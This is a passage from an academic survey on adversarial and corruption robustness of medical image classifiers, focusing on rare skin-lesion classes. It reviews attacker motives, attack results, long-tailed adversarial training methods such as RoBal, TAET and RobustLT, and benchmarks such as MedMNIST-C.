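A rare class has little effect on a classifier's overall robust accuracy, but Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Long Tail* that class frequencies do not constrain attackers, who can deliberately target tail classes. Suppose a skin classifier withstands attacks on 60% of nevi and on none of the dermatofibromas. Anyone who wanted to hide a dermatofibroma from it would always succeed. With HAM10000's mix of classes, though, raising the dermatofibroma figure to 60% would add only 0.7 points to overall robust accuracy, so developers who track only that number have little reason to improve it.

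Researchers who take this view want a classifier to withstand attacks on every class. Since 2021 they have developed adversarial training methods for long-tailed data.

### Motives for an attack

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues made an early and detailed case that medicine would attract attackers, mainly because of money. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011. Some hospitals and doctors already "upcode", or record whichever diagnosis pays best. If insurers start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before they pay, anyone who can change the algorithm's output can redirect payments. Drug trials offer another motive, since regulators increasingly accept measurements from medical images as evidence that a drug works. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical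 usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021) also considers it likely that competing interests in healthcare will produce attackers.

Finlayson and colleagues also argue that medical systems are technically easy targets. Hospitals take images in standard positions and lighting, so an attack does not have to survive changes of angle, as it would against a self-driving car. Most medical classifiers start from the same few pretrained networks, so an attacker can prepare an attack on a copy and expect it to work on the real system. Hospitals are also slow to replace software. In 2013, most American hospitals still used diagnosis codes published in 1978. A fraudster who alters the patient's own photograph is less likely to be discovered than one who submits someone else's melanoma photograph, because skin and retinal images are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints.

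The class at risk depends on the attacker's motive. A clinic that wants to bill for removing melanomas would alter photographs of harmless moles, which are a head class. An insurer that wants to avoid paying for treatment would alter images that show the disease, which may belong to a tail class. Upcoding, the clinic's practice, is better documented than the insurer's and mostly threatens common, harmless classes, which is a reason to defend every class and not only the rare ones. However, Finlayson and colleagues described plausible scenarios, not attacks that had happened.

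### How easily medical classifiers break

To test the threat, Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers from a pretrained ResNet-50, one each to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in dermatoscope images. PGD attacks were highly successful against all three, whether or not the attacker had full access to the network. Each classifier chose between only two classes, so the experiment did not address rare classes.

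*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) also compared medical images with everyday photographs. According to a summary in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025), the medical images were much more vulnerable. One suggested reason is that their fine, complex textures make the network's loss change sharply when the image changes slightly. Another is that developers use networks designed for everyday photographs, and these networks may be larger than the medical task requires.

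Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. A nonrobust feature is a pattern that helps predict the diagnosis on ordinary images, but that a tiny change can turn into evidence for a different class. People generally can't recognise such patterns. To test whether medical classifiers use them, Mouton and colleagues trained a network on each of five MedMNIST datasets. They then altered its training images slightly, until the network gave each one a randomly chosen label, and trained a new network on the altered images with those labels.

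To a radiologist, this new training set would look like ordinary images with the wrong labels, because the visible anatomy still belonged to the original class and only the tiny alterations matched the labels. The new network still reached 59.2% balanced accuracy on unaltered bowel tissue slides, where guessing among the nine classes gives 11%. It must have learned patterns that people can't see but that do correlate with the diagnosis.

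An attacker can overwrite these patterns with a very small perturbation. AutoAttack, limited to perturbations of 4/255, reduced the ordinary networks to essentially 0% balanced accuracy on all five datasets. Adversarial training with the same limit gave the following balanced accuracies, in percent.

| Dataset | Images | Random guessing | Unaltered images | After AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
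| PathMNIST | Bowel tissue slides | 11 | 76.1 | 57.5 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 50 | 83.7 | 73.9 |
| OctMNIST | Retinal scans | 25 | 72.6 | 59.0 |
| OrganSMNIST | Abdominal CT | 9 | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | 50 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

The defence works, but it makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered images. Balanced accuracy on these fell from 88.6% to 76.1% for the tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% for the retinal scans. This loss would affect all of a hospital's patients, even if nobody attacked the system. The scores after an attack also look better than they are for the two datasets with only two classes, because guessing would score 50%. The 64.8% on breast ultrasound is only about 15 points above that. These scores are averages over classes, so accuracy on one class could have collapsed without the average showing it. The five datasets did not include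 DermaMNIST, and the attack budget was half the 8/255 usual in research on long-tailed data.

Some high attack success rates are weaker evidence. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven networks on four medical datasets. On DermaMNIST, attacks with full access to a convolutional network succeeded 99.5% of the time on average. But the networks were pretrained on everyday photographs and never fine-tuned on the medical images. They couldn't diagnose skin lesions even without an attack, so their wrong answers under attack prove little. The paper's description of the attack budgets is still useful. A change of 2/255 is nearly invisible, while one of 32/255 is plain to see.

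### Robustness falls from head to tail

Early medical work on adversarial training did not test tail classes. Margeloiu and colleagues cut HAM10000 to three equal classes, each with 800 training images and 299 test images. The total of 1,099 per class is exactly the number of benign keratoses in the dataset, so they had kept the only three classes large enough for such a split. They also had a different aim, which was to produce clearer maps of the image regions that influence the network.

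The first detailed evidence on tail classes came from everyday photographs. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used CIFAR-10-LT, a long-tailed version of a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The long-tailed version is made by removing images so that each class is smaller than the one before. The paper mainly used an imbalance ratio of 50, with 5,000 training images in the largest class and 100 in the smallest.

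After adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, recall under attack was highest for the head classes and lowest for the tail classes, much like clean recall after ordinary training. The tail classes gained little protection and lost the most clean recall. Over all classes, clean accuracy dropped from 77.2% to 62.3%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from zero to 28.2%.

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, ran standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT with a smaller network. Its overall accuracy was 52.7% on clean images and 29.3% after a PGD attack, but its accuracy on the tail class was only 12.7% and 1.0%.

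Wu and colleagues also trained on a balanced dataset with the same total number of images. The head classes of the long-tailed dataset were more robust than the same classes in the balanced one. They attribute this to the network's bias towards predicting a head class when an attack makes its prediction uncertain, which is often correct for head images but harmful for tail images. Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, observed this bias directly. On balanced data, the network spread its predictions for attacked training images evenly over the classes, but on long-tailed data it labelled most of them as head classes.

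### Boundary error

Low robustness can mean that the network does not recognise a class at all, or that it does but attacks easily change its answer. Wu and colleagues separate the two with a simple equation:

$$A_{\text{rob}} = A_{\text{nat}} - R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

$A_{\text{rob}}$ is robust accuracy and $A_{\text{nat}}$ is clean accuracy. The boundary error, $R_{\text{bdy}}$, is the share of images that the network labels correctly when they are unaltered but incorrectly under attack. These images lie so close to the decision boundary between classes that a permitted change can move them across it. The equation leaves out the rare attacks that turn a wrong answer into a right one. For the tail class in Cho and colleagues' experiment, clean accuracy was 12.7% and boundary error was 11.7%, so robust accuracy was 1.0%. Even a perfect defence could not have raised robust accuracy above 12.7%,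 so the network first had to recognise the class better.

Rebalancing improves recognition, but much of the improvement disappears under attack. When Wu and colleagues added balanced softmax to adversarial training, clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.5%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 28.2% to 30.6%. Boundary error, the share of images classified correctly when clean but misclassified under attack, grew from 34.2% to 43.9%, so about four fifths of the gain in clean accuracy was on images that an attacker could still get misclassified. Resampling lowered clean accuracy to 58.6% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 24.3%.

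### Why adversarial training can hurt the tail

Cho and colleagues prove that in a simple model, adversarial training makes the tail class less robust than ordinary training does. The model has two classes, with $r$ head images for every tail image. Each image consists of $n$ numbers, which average $+\eta$ in the head class and $-\eta$ in the tail class, with random variation of standard deviation 1. The attacker can shift each number by up to $\epsilon$, which is less than $\eta$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the tail class's error rate under attack is

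$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,\eta}\right)$$

for the best ordinary classifier and

$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\epsilon)}\right)$$

for the best adversarially trained one. The two formulas differ only in the last denominator. An attack moves the classes closer together, so each image provides weaker evidence. A classifier trained on attacked images therefore relies more on the class frequencies, and these favour the head class.

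With $n = 2$, $\eta = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and an imbalance ratio of 5, adversarial training lowers the overall error under attack from 15.8% to 13.8%, as expected. The head class's error drops from 10.1% to 3.3%, but the tail class's rises from 44.5% to 66.7%.

An experiment on CIFAR-10-LT was consistent with this at a budget of 2/255, where the ordinary network was more robust on the tail classes. The result can't hold at the usual 8/255, because Wu and colleagues' ordinary network had zero accuracy at that budget. The model also makes the remedy look too easy. Its error would be 24.0% for both classes after subtracting the logarithm of the class frequencies, as in logit adjustment, but in real experiments tail classes stay weaker than head classes even with balanced softmax. The model leaves out the other difficulty with tail classes, which is learning what they look like from very few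 images.

### RoBal and AT-BSL

RoBal, the method that Wu and colleagues proposed, changes the network's last layer as well as the loss. An ordinary last layer scores class $i$ by comparing the image's feature vector $f$ with a weight vector $W_i$ for the class:

$$z_i = \|W_i\|\,\|f\|\cos\theta_i + b_i.$$

Wu and colleagues saw a problem with both lengths in this formula. The weight vectors of tail classes tend to be shorter, which lowers their scores. Successful attacks also tend to lengthen the feature vector more than failed ones do. RoBal therefore ignores the lengths and uses only the angle $\theta_i$. For an attacked image of class $y$, it calculates the training scores

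$$u_y = s\,(\cos\theta_y - m_y) + b_y, \qquad u_i = b_i + s\cos\theta_i \;\text{ for every other class } i,$$

and puts them into the usual softmax loss, $-\log\big(e^{u_y}/\sum_k e^{u_k}\big)$.

The constant $s$ scales the cosine, which otherwise ranges only from −1 to 1. The term $b_i = \tau_b \log n_i$ comes from balanced softmax, where $n_i$ is the size of class $i$. The margin is $m_y = (\tau_m/s)\log(n_y/n_{\min}) + m_0$. Although the method is meant to help small classes, the margin is larger for bigger ones because balanced softmax sets such a weak requirement for the head classes that the network learns them less sharply. The margin restores part of that requirement. RoBal also penalises differences between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image, and it can adjust the logits again at test time.

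Later researchers found most of RoBal's components unnecessary. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024), Yue, Mou and colleagues added them to standard adversarial training one at a time. Balanced softmax alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT from 26.8% to 29.5%. The complete RoBal also reached 29.5%, but needed nearly twice the training time and memory. Li and colleagues argue that RoBal's angle-only layer mainly weakens the gradients that PGD needs, which makes the attack fail without making the network more robust.

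Yue and colleagues therefore kept only balanced softmax and called the method AT-BSL. It uses PGD with the ordinary loss to produce attacked images, then trains the network on them with balanced softmax. As in RoBal, a setting $\tau_b$ scales the logarithm of the class size.

AT-BSL suffers from robust overfitting. As training continues, the network gets better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Wang and colleagues found that its robustness peaked around the 25th of 100 passes through the data. Yue and colleagues found that data augmentation, which randomly transforms the training images, both reduced this decline and raised robustness. Augmentation seems to help because it makes the images more varied. One of their methods draws on 14 operations, including rotation, shearing and changes of colour, but when they limited it to one, only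 contrast changes improved robustness. Developers would have to choose these operations carefully for skin images, since changing a lesion's colours can remove evidence that a dermatologist would use.

### REAT

Li and colleagues try to correct the bias in the attacks themselves. Their method, REAT, counts how many attacked images the network assigned to each class in the previous pass through the data. If $a_i$ attacked images landed in class $i$, which has $n_i$ training images, REAT calculates an effective number $E_i$ with the formula from class-balanced loss, using $a_i$ as the class size and $\beta_i = (n_i-1)/n_i$. From this it derives a weight,

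$$w_i = \frac{C}{E_i \sum_j 1/E_j}.$$

The weight multiplies the loss that the attack tries to maximise. It is small for classes that many attacked images already fall into. Over time, more attacked images should therefore fall into tail classes, and the network should learn more about the boundaries of those classes.

The weight alone should not change the attack, because standard PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying the loss by a positive number does not change that sign. Li and colleagues report five times as many attacked images landing in tail classes, but they combined the weight with a rebalanced loss, which may account for most of the increase.

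REAT also adds a penalty that pushes the features of tail classes away from those of other classes. Otherwise the head classes take up most of the feature space, and the network tends to assign unclear images to them.

### A balanced teacher

Cho and colleagues found that adversarial training on a small balanced dataset protected tail classes better than AT-BSL did on the full long-tailed one. They therefore train two networks of the same design, one as a teacher for the other. They adversarially train the teacher on a balanced dataset, which they build by repeating tail images and discarding some head images. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50, each class in this dataset has 2,500 images, 25 times as many as the smallest class originally had.

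The student then trains on the full dataset with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BSL}}(f(x'), y) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}(f(x'), f_B(x)).$$

The left-hand term is balanced softmax on the attacked image, as in AT-BSL. The other term penalises the difference between the student's output on the attacked image, $f(x')$, and the teacher's output on the clean one, $f_B(x)$. The student thus learns from all the head images while copying a teacher that handles the tail better. This is called self-distillation because the teacher is not a larger or stronger network.

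On DermaMNIST, the same recipe would give each class about 2,350 images. It would discard half of the nevus images and repeat each of the 80 dermatofibroma images about 29 times. As with ordinary oversampling, the teacher could memorise those 80 images, and the student would reproduce its errors.

### TAET's two stages

Wang and colleagues' TAET measures a class's weakness by its loss during training instead of its size. They point out that a class with many images can still be weak, as one of the larger classes of CIFAR-10-LT was in a model trained with AT-BSL.

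TAET trains on unaltered images for the first 40 of 100 passes through the data, so the network is reasonably accurate before the attacks begin. This schedule raised clean accuracy by 7.2 points and balanced robustness under AutoAttack by 1.0 point compared with using attacks from the start. If a pass with ten-step attacks takes 11 times as much computation as a normal one, the schedule also cuts the computation for the whole training run by about a third.

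In the second stage, TAET trains on attacked images with a loss made of three terms. With $\mathcal{L}_c$ for the average loss on class $c$ and $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ for the mean over the $C$ classes, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{c}\mathcal{L}_c \;+\; \frac{\beta}{C}\sum_{c}\left(\mathcal{L}_c-\bar{\mathcal{L}}\right)^2 \;+\; \gamma\sum_{c}\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_c}{\sum_j \mathcal{L}_j}\right)^2.$$

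The $\alpha$ term, balanced cross-class loss, counts every class equally. The $\beta$ term, hierarchical deviation loss, penalises classes whose loss is far from the mean. The $\gamma$ term, rare class emphasis loss, grows when one class accounts for a large share of the total loss. Despite its name, it does not use class sizes, so it emphasises any class with a high loss, rare or common. Wang and colleagues set all three coefficients to 0.1.

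Suppose six of seven classes have a loss of 1 and the seventh has a loss of 3. Without their coefficients, the three terms are 1.29, 0.49 and 0.19. If the seventh class's loss falls to 1, the terms fall to 1, 0 and 0.14.

The deviation term could make the strong classes worse, because it also shrinks when their losses rise. With equal coefficients, the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ terms together push up the loss of any class whose loss is more than 0.5 below the mean. This would not happen in the example, where the strong classes are 0.29 below the mean. But if the weak class had a loss of 5, they would be 0.57 below it, and training would start to make them worse. On DermaMNIST the strongest class is probably nevus, so improving other classes could worsen predictions for some patients with ordinary moles.

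### RobustLT's class-specific budgets

The methods so far use the same perturbation budget for every training image. RobustLT, from Zhang and colleagues, gives tail classes a larger budget and head classes a smaller one. Training on strongly altered images of a tail class moves the decision boundary away from that class and towards the head classes. Testing still uses the same budget for all classes.

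If class $y$ makes up a share $P(y)$ of the training set, and the largest class is $K_y$ times as big as class $y$, its training budget is

$$\epsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon + \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}\;\epsilon.$$

The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how unequal the budgets are. The sum in the denominator ensures that the budgets average $\epsilon$ over all training images.

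Take a dataset with 90% of its images in one class and 10% in the other, and let $\alpha = 0.3$. For the larger class $K = 1$, and since $\log 1 = 0$, its budget is $0.7\epsilon$. For the smaller class $K = 9$, so $\sqrt{\log 9} = 1.48$. The denominator is $0.1 \times 1.48 = 0.148$, which makes the fraction 10, and the budget is

$$0.7\,\epsilon + 0.3 \times 10\,\epsilon = 3.7\,\epsilon.$$

The average budget is $0.9 \times 0.7\epsilon + 0.1 \times 3.7\epsilon = \epsilon$, as intended. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 8/255, the budgets are 5.6/255 for the common class and 29.6/255 for the rare one.

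RobustLT also raises the budgets gradually from zero, because the attacks change quickly early in training and can make it unstable. In one example, Zhang and colleagues spread this warm-up over the first 80% of training.

### Could a large budget erase a lesion?

A budget of 29.6/255 is close to the 32/255 that Curl and colleagues describe as clearly visible. An attack can darken one area and brighten another, so it can reduce the contrast between them by up to twice the budget. If the rare class were melanoma, PGD could erase a border that differed from the surrounding skin by fewer than 59 of the 255 brightness steps. The training image would still be labelled "melanoma" but might no longer show one. The network would have to learn the label from the background or from chance details, much as it would from a mislabelled image. PGD searches for the change that most increases the loss, and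 removing the signs of the disease is an obvious way to increase it.

Zhang and colleagues' theory includes such a limit. In their simplified model, some features are strong and others weak, and the training budget should lie between the two strengths. The network then learns to ignore the weak features, which an attacker can reverse, and to rely on the strong ones. Above the upper limit, the attack can reverse the strong features too. Robustness also fell in their experiments when $\alpha$ was too large. But they used everyday photographs, in which a ship remains recognisable after fairly large changes. The upper limit could be far lower for a faint pigment network.

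The two-class example is also an extreme case because, with only two classes, the square roots cancel out and the smaller class receives all of the redistributed budget. In DermaMNIST, six smaller classes would share it. With the same $\alpha$ of 0.3, dermatofibroma would get about $1.9\epsilon$, or 15.5/255, and melanoma $1.5\epsilon$, or 12.2/255. These budgets are less alarming, but an attack at 15.5/255 could still remove a contrast of 31 steps, compared with 16 at the normal budget. Developers could check for the problem quite easily by asking a dermatologist to diagnose some of the attacked training images.

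### MCAT

Manifold-constrained adversarial training (MCAT) is meant to prevent attacks from producing training examples that no longer resemble their class. In *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) argue that tail classes are particularly at risk. Because a tail class has few real images to define it, an attack can easily push an image's features into a region where no real image would lie, and training is then wasted on defending that region.

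For each class, they train a small generator $G_y$ that turns random noise $z$ into feature vectors typical of the class. The distance from a feature vector $u$ to the class is then

$$d_y(u) = \min_z \|u - G_y(z)\|^2.$$

The training problem becomes

$$\min_\Theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \Big(\ell(f_\Theta(x+\delta), y) - \lambda\, d_y\big(\phi_\Theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big)\right] + \beta R_{\text{geom}}.$$

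Here $\phi_\Theta(x+\delta)$ is the feature vector of the attacked image. The attack still maximizes the loss $\ell$, but with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of distance from the class. $R_{\text{geom}}$ pushes the class weight vectors toward equal lengths and equal angles between them, so that no class is squeezed between larger neighbours. For seven classes, the largest equal angle possible is about 99.6 degrees.

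This idea could help with erased lesions, because an image that had lost its signs of melanoma should end up far from other melanomas in feature space. But the published training rule for the generators may undermine it. The rule minimises the squared distance between $G_y(z)$ and the features of real images, with the noise and the image drawn independently, so the best generator ignores the noise and always outputs the average feature vector of the class. The penalty would then keep attacked images close to that average, which suits a class whose images look alike better than a disease with several different appearances.

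### CGRm

Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, also consider which wrong class the attacked images are assigned to. Two classes may be equally weak, but one may have nearly all its images misclassified as a single neighbouring class, while the other has them misclassified as many different classes. Their method, CGRm, keeps RobustLT's class-specific budgets and regularly attacks a sample of the training images to see which classes they are mistaken for.

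For each pair of classes, it calculates

$$G_{ij} = P_{ij} \times \sqrt{\frac{n_j}{n_{\max}}} \times A_{ij}.$$

$P_{ij}$ is the share of attacked class $i$ images that the network labels as class $j$. The square root is larger when $j$ is a common class, and $A_{ij}$ is larger when the two classes have similar features. CGRm keeps only the few highest values for each class $i$ and rescales them. It then applies a margin loss to those pairs:

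$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = w_y\sum_{j\neq y} G_{yj}\,\max\left(0,\; m - z_y(x') + z_j(x')\right).$$

An attacked image adds nothing to this loss if its true class scores at least $m$ higher than class $j$. Otherwise, training raises the true class's score relative to that of class $j$. The weight $w_y$ is higher for classes with poor results in the latest check. The full objective also includes balanced softmax on clean images and a term that keeps the predictions for clean and attacked images similar. This term is stronger for weak classes.

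Suppose attacks turn equal numbers of melanomas into nevi and basal cell carcinomas, and the features are equally similar. With HAM10000's class sizes, the nevus error gets 3.6 times the weight of the carcinoma error. This is clinically appropriate, because mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole is more dangerous, but the difference in weight comes only from how common the classes are. In a dataset where a cancer is the head class, the formula would give more weight to errors that send patients for treatment they don't need. Developers could replace the square root with a measure of medical harm.

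The regular checks also need enough images. A tenth of DermaMNIST's training set would include about eight dermatofibromas, so one changed prediction would move that class's measured robustness by more than 12 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues reduce such noise by averaging over successive checks and capping the class weights.

### Tests on medical images

Of these methods, only TAET was introduced with a test on medical images. Wang and colleagues tested it on DermaMNIST and included AT-BSL in the comparison. RoBal, REAT, the balanced teacher, RobustLT, MCAT and CGRm were developed and tested on long-tailed versions of everyday photograph collections, mainly CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

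Those collections are easier to work with than a hospital's archive. Their tail classes are small only because researchers removed images from them, and CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images of every class, while DermaMNIST's has only about 23 of dermatofibroma. Wang and colleagues found that results for DermaMNIST's two smallest classes, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions, varied widely under every method they tried. They concede that adjusting the weights may not be enough for classes this rare. Increasing the $\gamma$ term might help, but they warn that it could lower overall performance.

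## The view that realistic image faults are the right test

Most skin clinics will probably never receive a photograph altered with PGD, but they will often receive blurred or badly lit ones. Some researchers conclude that robustness tests should sample the faults that occur in clinics. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, argue that realistic failures are more likely to come from compression, scanner differences, blur, noise or a partly covered image than from carefully optimised attacks. According to *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, a study of wrist fractures on X-rays, clinical models will inevitably receive poor images because faults arise whenever hospitals take, process and store images.

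This view replaces the worst case with an average. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of everyday photographs with 15 kinds of simulated fault at five severities. It defines the corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x)) = y)\big],$$

which is the accuracy on images from the population $D$, averaged over faults $c$ from a set $C$.

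### MedMNIST-C

Di Salvo and colleagues adapted this design to medicine in MedMNIST-C, which covers 12 datasets and nine imaging methods. JPEG compression and pixelation apply to all 12. The other faults depend on the equipment and, besides the skin faults described earlier, include the following.

| Images | Faults in addition to compression and pixelation |
|---|---|
| Bowel tissue slides, blood cells | Defocus, motion blur, brightness, contrast, saturation, stain deposits, air bubbles |
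| Chest X-rays, abdominal CT | Four kinds of noise, blur, brightness, contrast, gamma correction |
| Retinal photographs | Two kinds of noise, defocus, motion blur, low brightness, low contrast |
| Retinal OCT scans | Speckle noise, defocus, motion blur, low contrast |
| Breast ultrasound | Speckle noise, motion blur, brightness, low contrast |

Because many of these datasets are imbalanced, Di Salvo and colleagues use the balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy. Let $\text{BE}^f_{s,c}$ be the balanced error of model $f$ under fault $c$ at severity $s$. They add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a fixed reference:

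$$\text{BE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{BE}^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{BE}^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The relative balanced error counts only the errors that the fault adds to those on clean images:

$$\text{rBE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(\text{BE}^f_{s,c}-\text{BE}^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(\text{BE}^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-\text{BE}^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

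Averaging each ratio over all faults gives the model's two scores, which can rank models differently. Suppose blur raises AlexNet's balanced error from 20% to 40% at every severity, and a newer model's from 10% to 34%. The newer model's balanced error on blurred images is lower, at 34/40 or 85% of AlexNet's, but blur raises it by more, so its relative balanced error is 24/20, or 120%.

The next table gives averages over the 12 datasets. The accuracies are in percent, and the last two columns are percentages of AlexNet's errors.

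| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, corrupted | Points lost | Balanced error | Relative balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 | 76.3 | 59.9 |

ViT-B is a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches. It scored only 3.5 points higher than ResNet50 on clean images, but the faults lowered its score about a third as much as they lowered ResNet50's.

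VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet, yet its normalised score, the relative balanced error, is above 100%. This can happen because the score averages many ratios, and a fault that barely affects AlexNet produces a ratio with a small denominator, which can dominate the average. The points lost are easier to interpret, but they are also averaged over classes, so they don't show which class was affected.

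Di Salvo and colleagues also used the faults for training, by applying a randomly chosen one to the training images. This raised a ResNet18's average AUROC on the corrupted test sets by 9.2 points, from 84.1% to 93.3%, but those test sets contained the same faults used in training. When they tested it only on categories of fault left out of training, the gain was 4.0 points, about the same as the 3.9 from RandAugment, a generic method of varying training images. On DermaMNIST the gain fell from 16.3 points to 6.8. Developers who know a clinic's usual faults can hope for something like the larger gain on those faults, but probably not on faults that nobody anticipated.

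### Later results on MedMNIST-C

Plain accuracy can make a skin classifier look more robust than it is. In *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers*, Shehu, Flomo and colleagues (2026) compared LiteMed-ViT, a very small transformer for portable devices, with a ResNet18 and three compact convolutional networks. On DermaMNIST at the highest severity, all three compact networks scored below 66.9%, the score a model would get by always answering "nevus". LiteMed-ViT lost 4.7 points between the mildest and the highest severity, while the other four networks lost 7.4 to 9.5.

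However, a model that always answered "nevus" would lose no accuracy when images were corrupted, and LiteMed-ViT already tended towards that answer. On clean images it recognised 95% of the nevi, 31% of the melanomas and none of the 23 dermatofibromas. Correcting its scores for class frequency raised melanoma recall to 56% and dermatofibroma recall to 29%, but lowered nevus recall to 80%. When every network was given the same correction, LiteMed-ViT still had higher average accuracy on corrupted images than the compact networks (64.0%, against 60.0% for SqueezeNet), so its advantage was not only due to a bias towards nevi. But nevi still account for two thirds of the weight in this accuracy figure, and Shehu and colleagues report per-class recall only for clean images.

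Scores on this benchmark also depend heavily on the set-up. On corrupted PathMNIST images, an ordinary network trained by Mouton and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 24.9%, while Shehu and colleagues' ResNet18 had an accuracy of 79.1%. The choice of measure can't explain much of this gap, because PathMNIST's classes are similar in size. Shehu and colleagues started from a pretrained network and varied the colours of the training images. They also added the faults at 128×128 pixels before shrinking the images to 28×28, which probably averaged away some of the damage. They caution that their figures are for comparing models within their own study.

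### How realistic the simulated faults are

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, doubt that MedMNIST-C represents real imaging problems. They object that its images are low-resolution and that it uses different faults for each imaging method. Their alternative, MediMeta-C, applies the same seven general faults to five datasets. The resolution complaint seems misplaced for the original benchmark, which uses 224×224 images, but it applies to the many studies that shrink them.

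Other evidence supports including faults specific to each imaging method, since a test without them would miss some of the most damaging faults. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests large pretrained medical models on 40 faults. When the task was to outline a lesion or organ, 9 of the 15 most damaging faults were specific to medical imaging, such as motion artefacts in retinal scans. This doesn't prove that specific faults are worse than general ones, since 28 of the 40 are specific. On skin images, specific faults reduced one fully fine-tuned model's overlap with the correct outline by 3.4 points, against 2.0 for general faults, but on brain scans the order was reversed (1.1 against 2.2).

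Blur and noise at the same severity level may not be equally bad. Cui and colleagues also address this problem, by adjusting the strength of each fault until the image's structural similarity to the original falls within a set range, for example 0.70 to 0.79 at level 3. This makes the levels visually comparable, though a small visual change could still hide the one detail that a diagnosis depends on.

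### Probabilistic robustness

MedMNIST-C applies each fault at five fixed settings. Probabilistic robustness treats the fault as random and measures how often the model still gives the right answer. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, and random changes $\delta$ no larger than $\gamma$, it is

$$\text{PR}(x,\gamma) = P_{\delta\sim \text{Pr}(\cdot\mid x),\;\|\delta\|\le\gamma}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

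A tester estimates probabilistic robustness by applying many random changes to an image and counting how often the classifier is still correct. If it still recognises a melanoma under 990 of 1,000 random changes, its probabilistic robustness on that image is about 99%. Its adversarial robustness on the same image is zero, because at least one permitted change causes a misclassification.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tests classifiers on PathMNIST under realistic image faults. A ResNet-18 with 90.68% accuracy on clean slides had a probabilistic robustness of 77.03% under changes of colour saturation, 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. A ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean slides but hardly better under motion blur, at 40.74%.

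PathMNIST has no long tail. Its largest class holds 14.3% of the images, while nine equal classes would hold 11.1% each. Class imbalance therefore does not explain why motion blur removed more than half of the network's accuracy. The study does not show how the loss was spread over the nine tissue types, or how blur would affect a class with 80 training images.

### Training against faults and attacks together

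People who disagree about the right test may still use similar training, because adversarial training also protects against many ordinary faults. Mouton and colleagues found that it raised balanced accuracy on MedMNIST-C from 24.9% to 45.8% for PathMNIST and from 27.7% to 60.9% for OctMNIST, where guessing would score 25%. Of their five datasets, only PneumoniaMNIST didn't benefit. They attribute the gains to the network relying less on fragile patterns, which noise and blur can destroy as easily as an attacker can. They did not test whether training on simulated faults would have worked as well.

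*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with 229 models trained on seven non-medical datasets. Adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. Methods designed for random faults kept higher accuracy on clean images but protected less against attacks.

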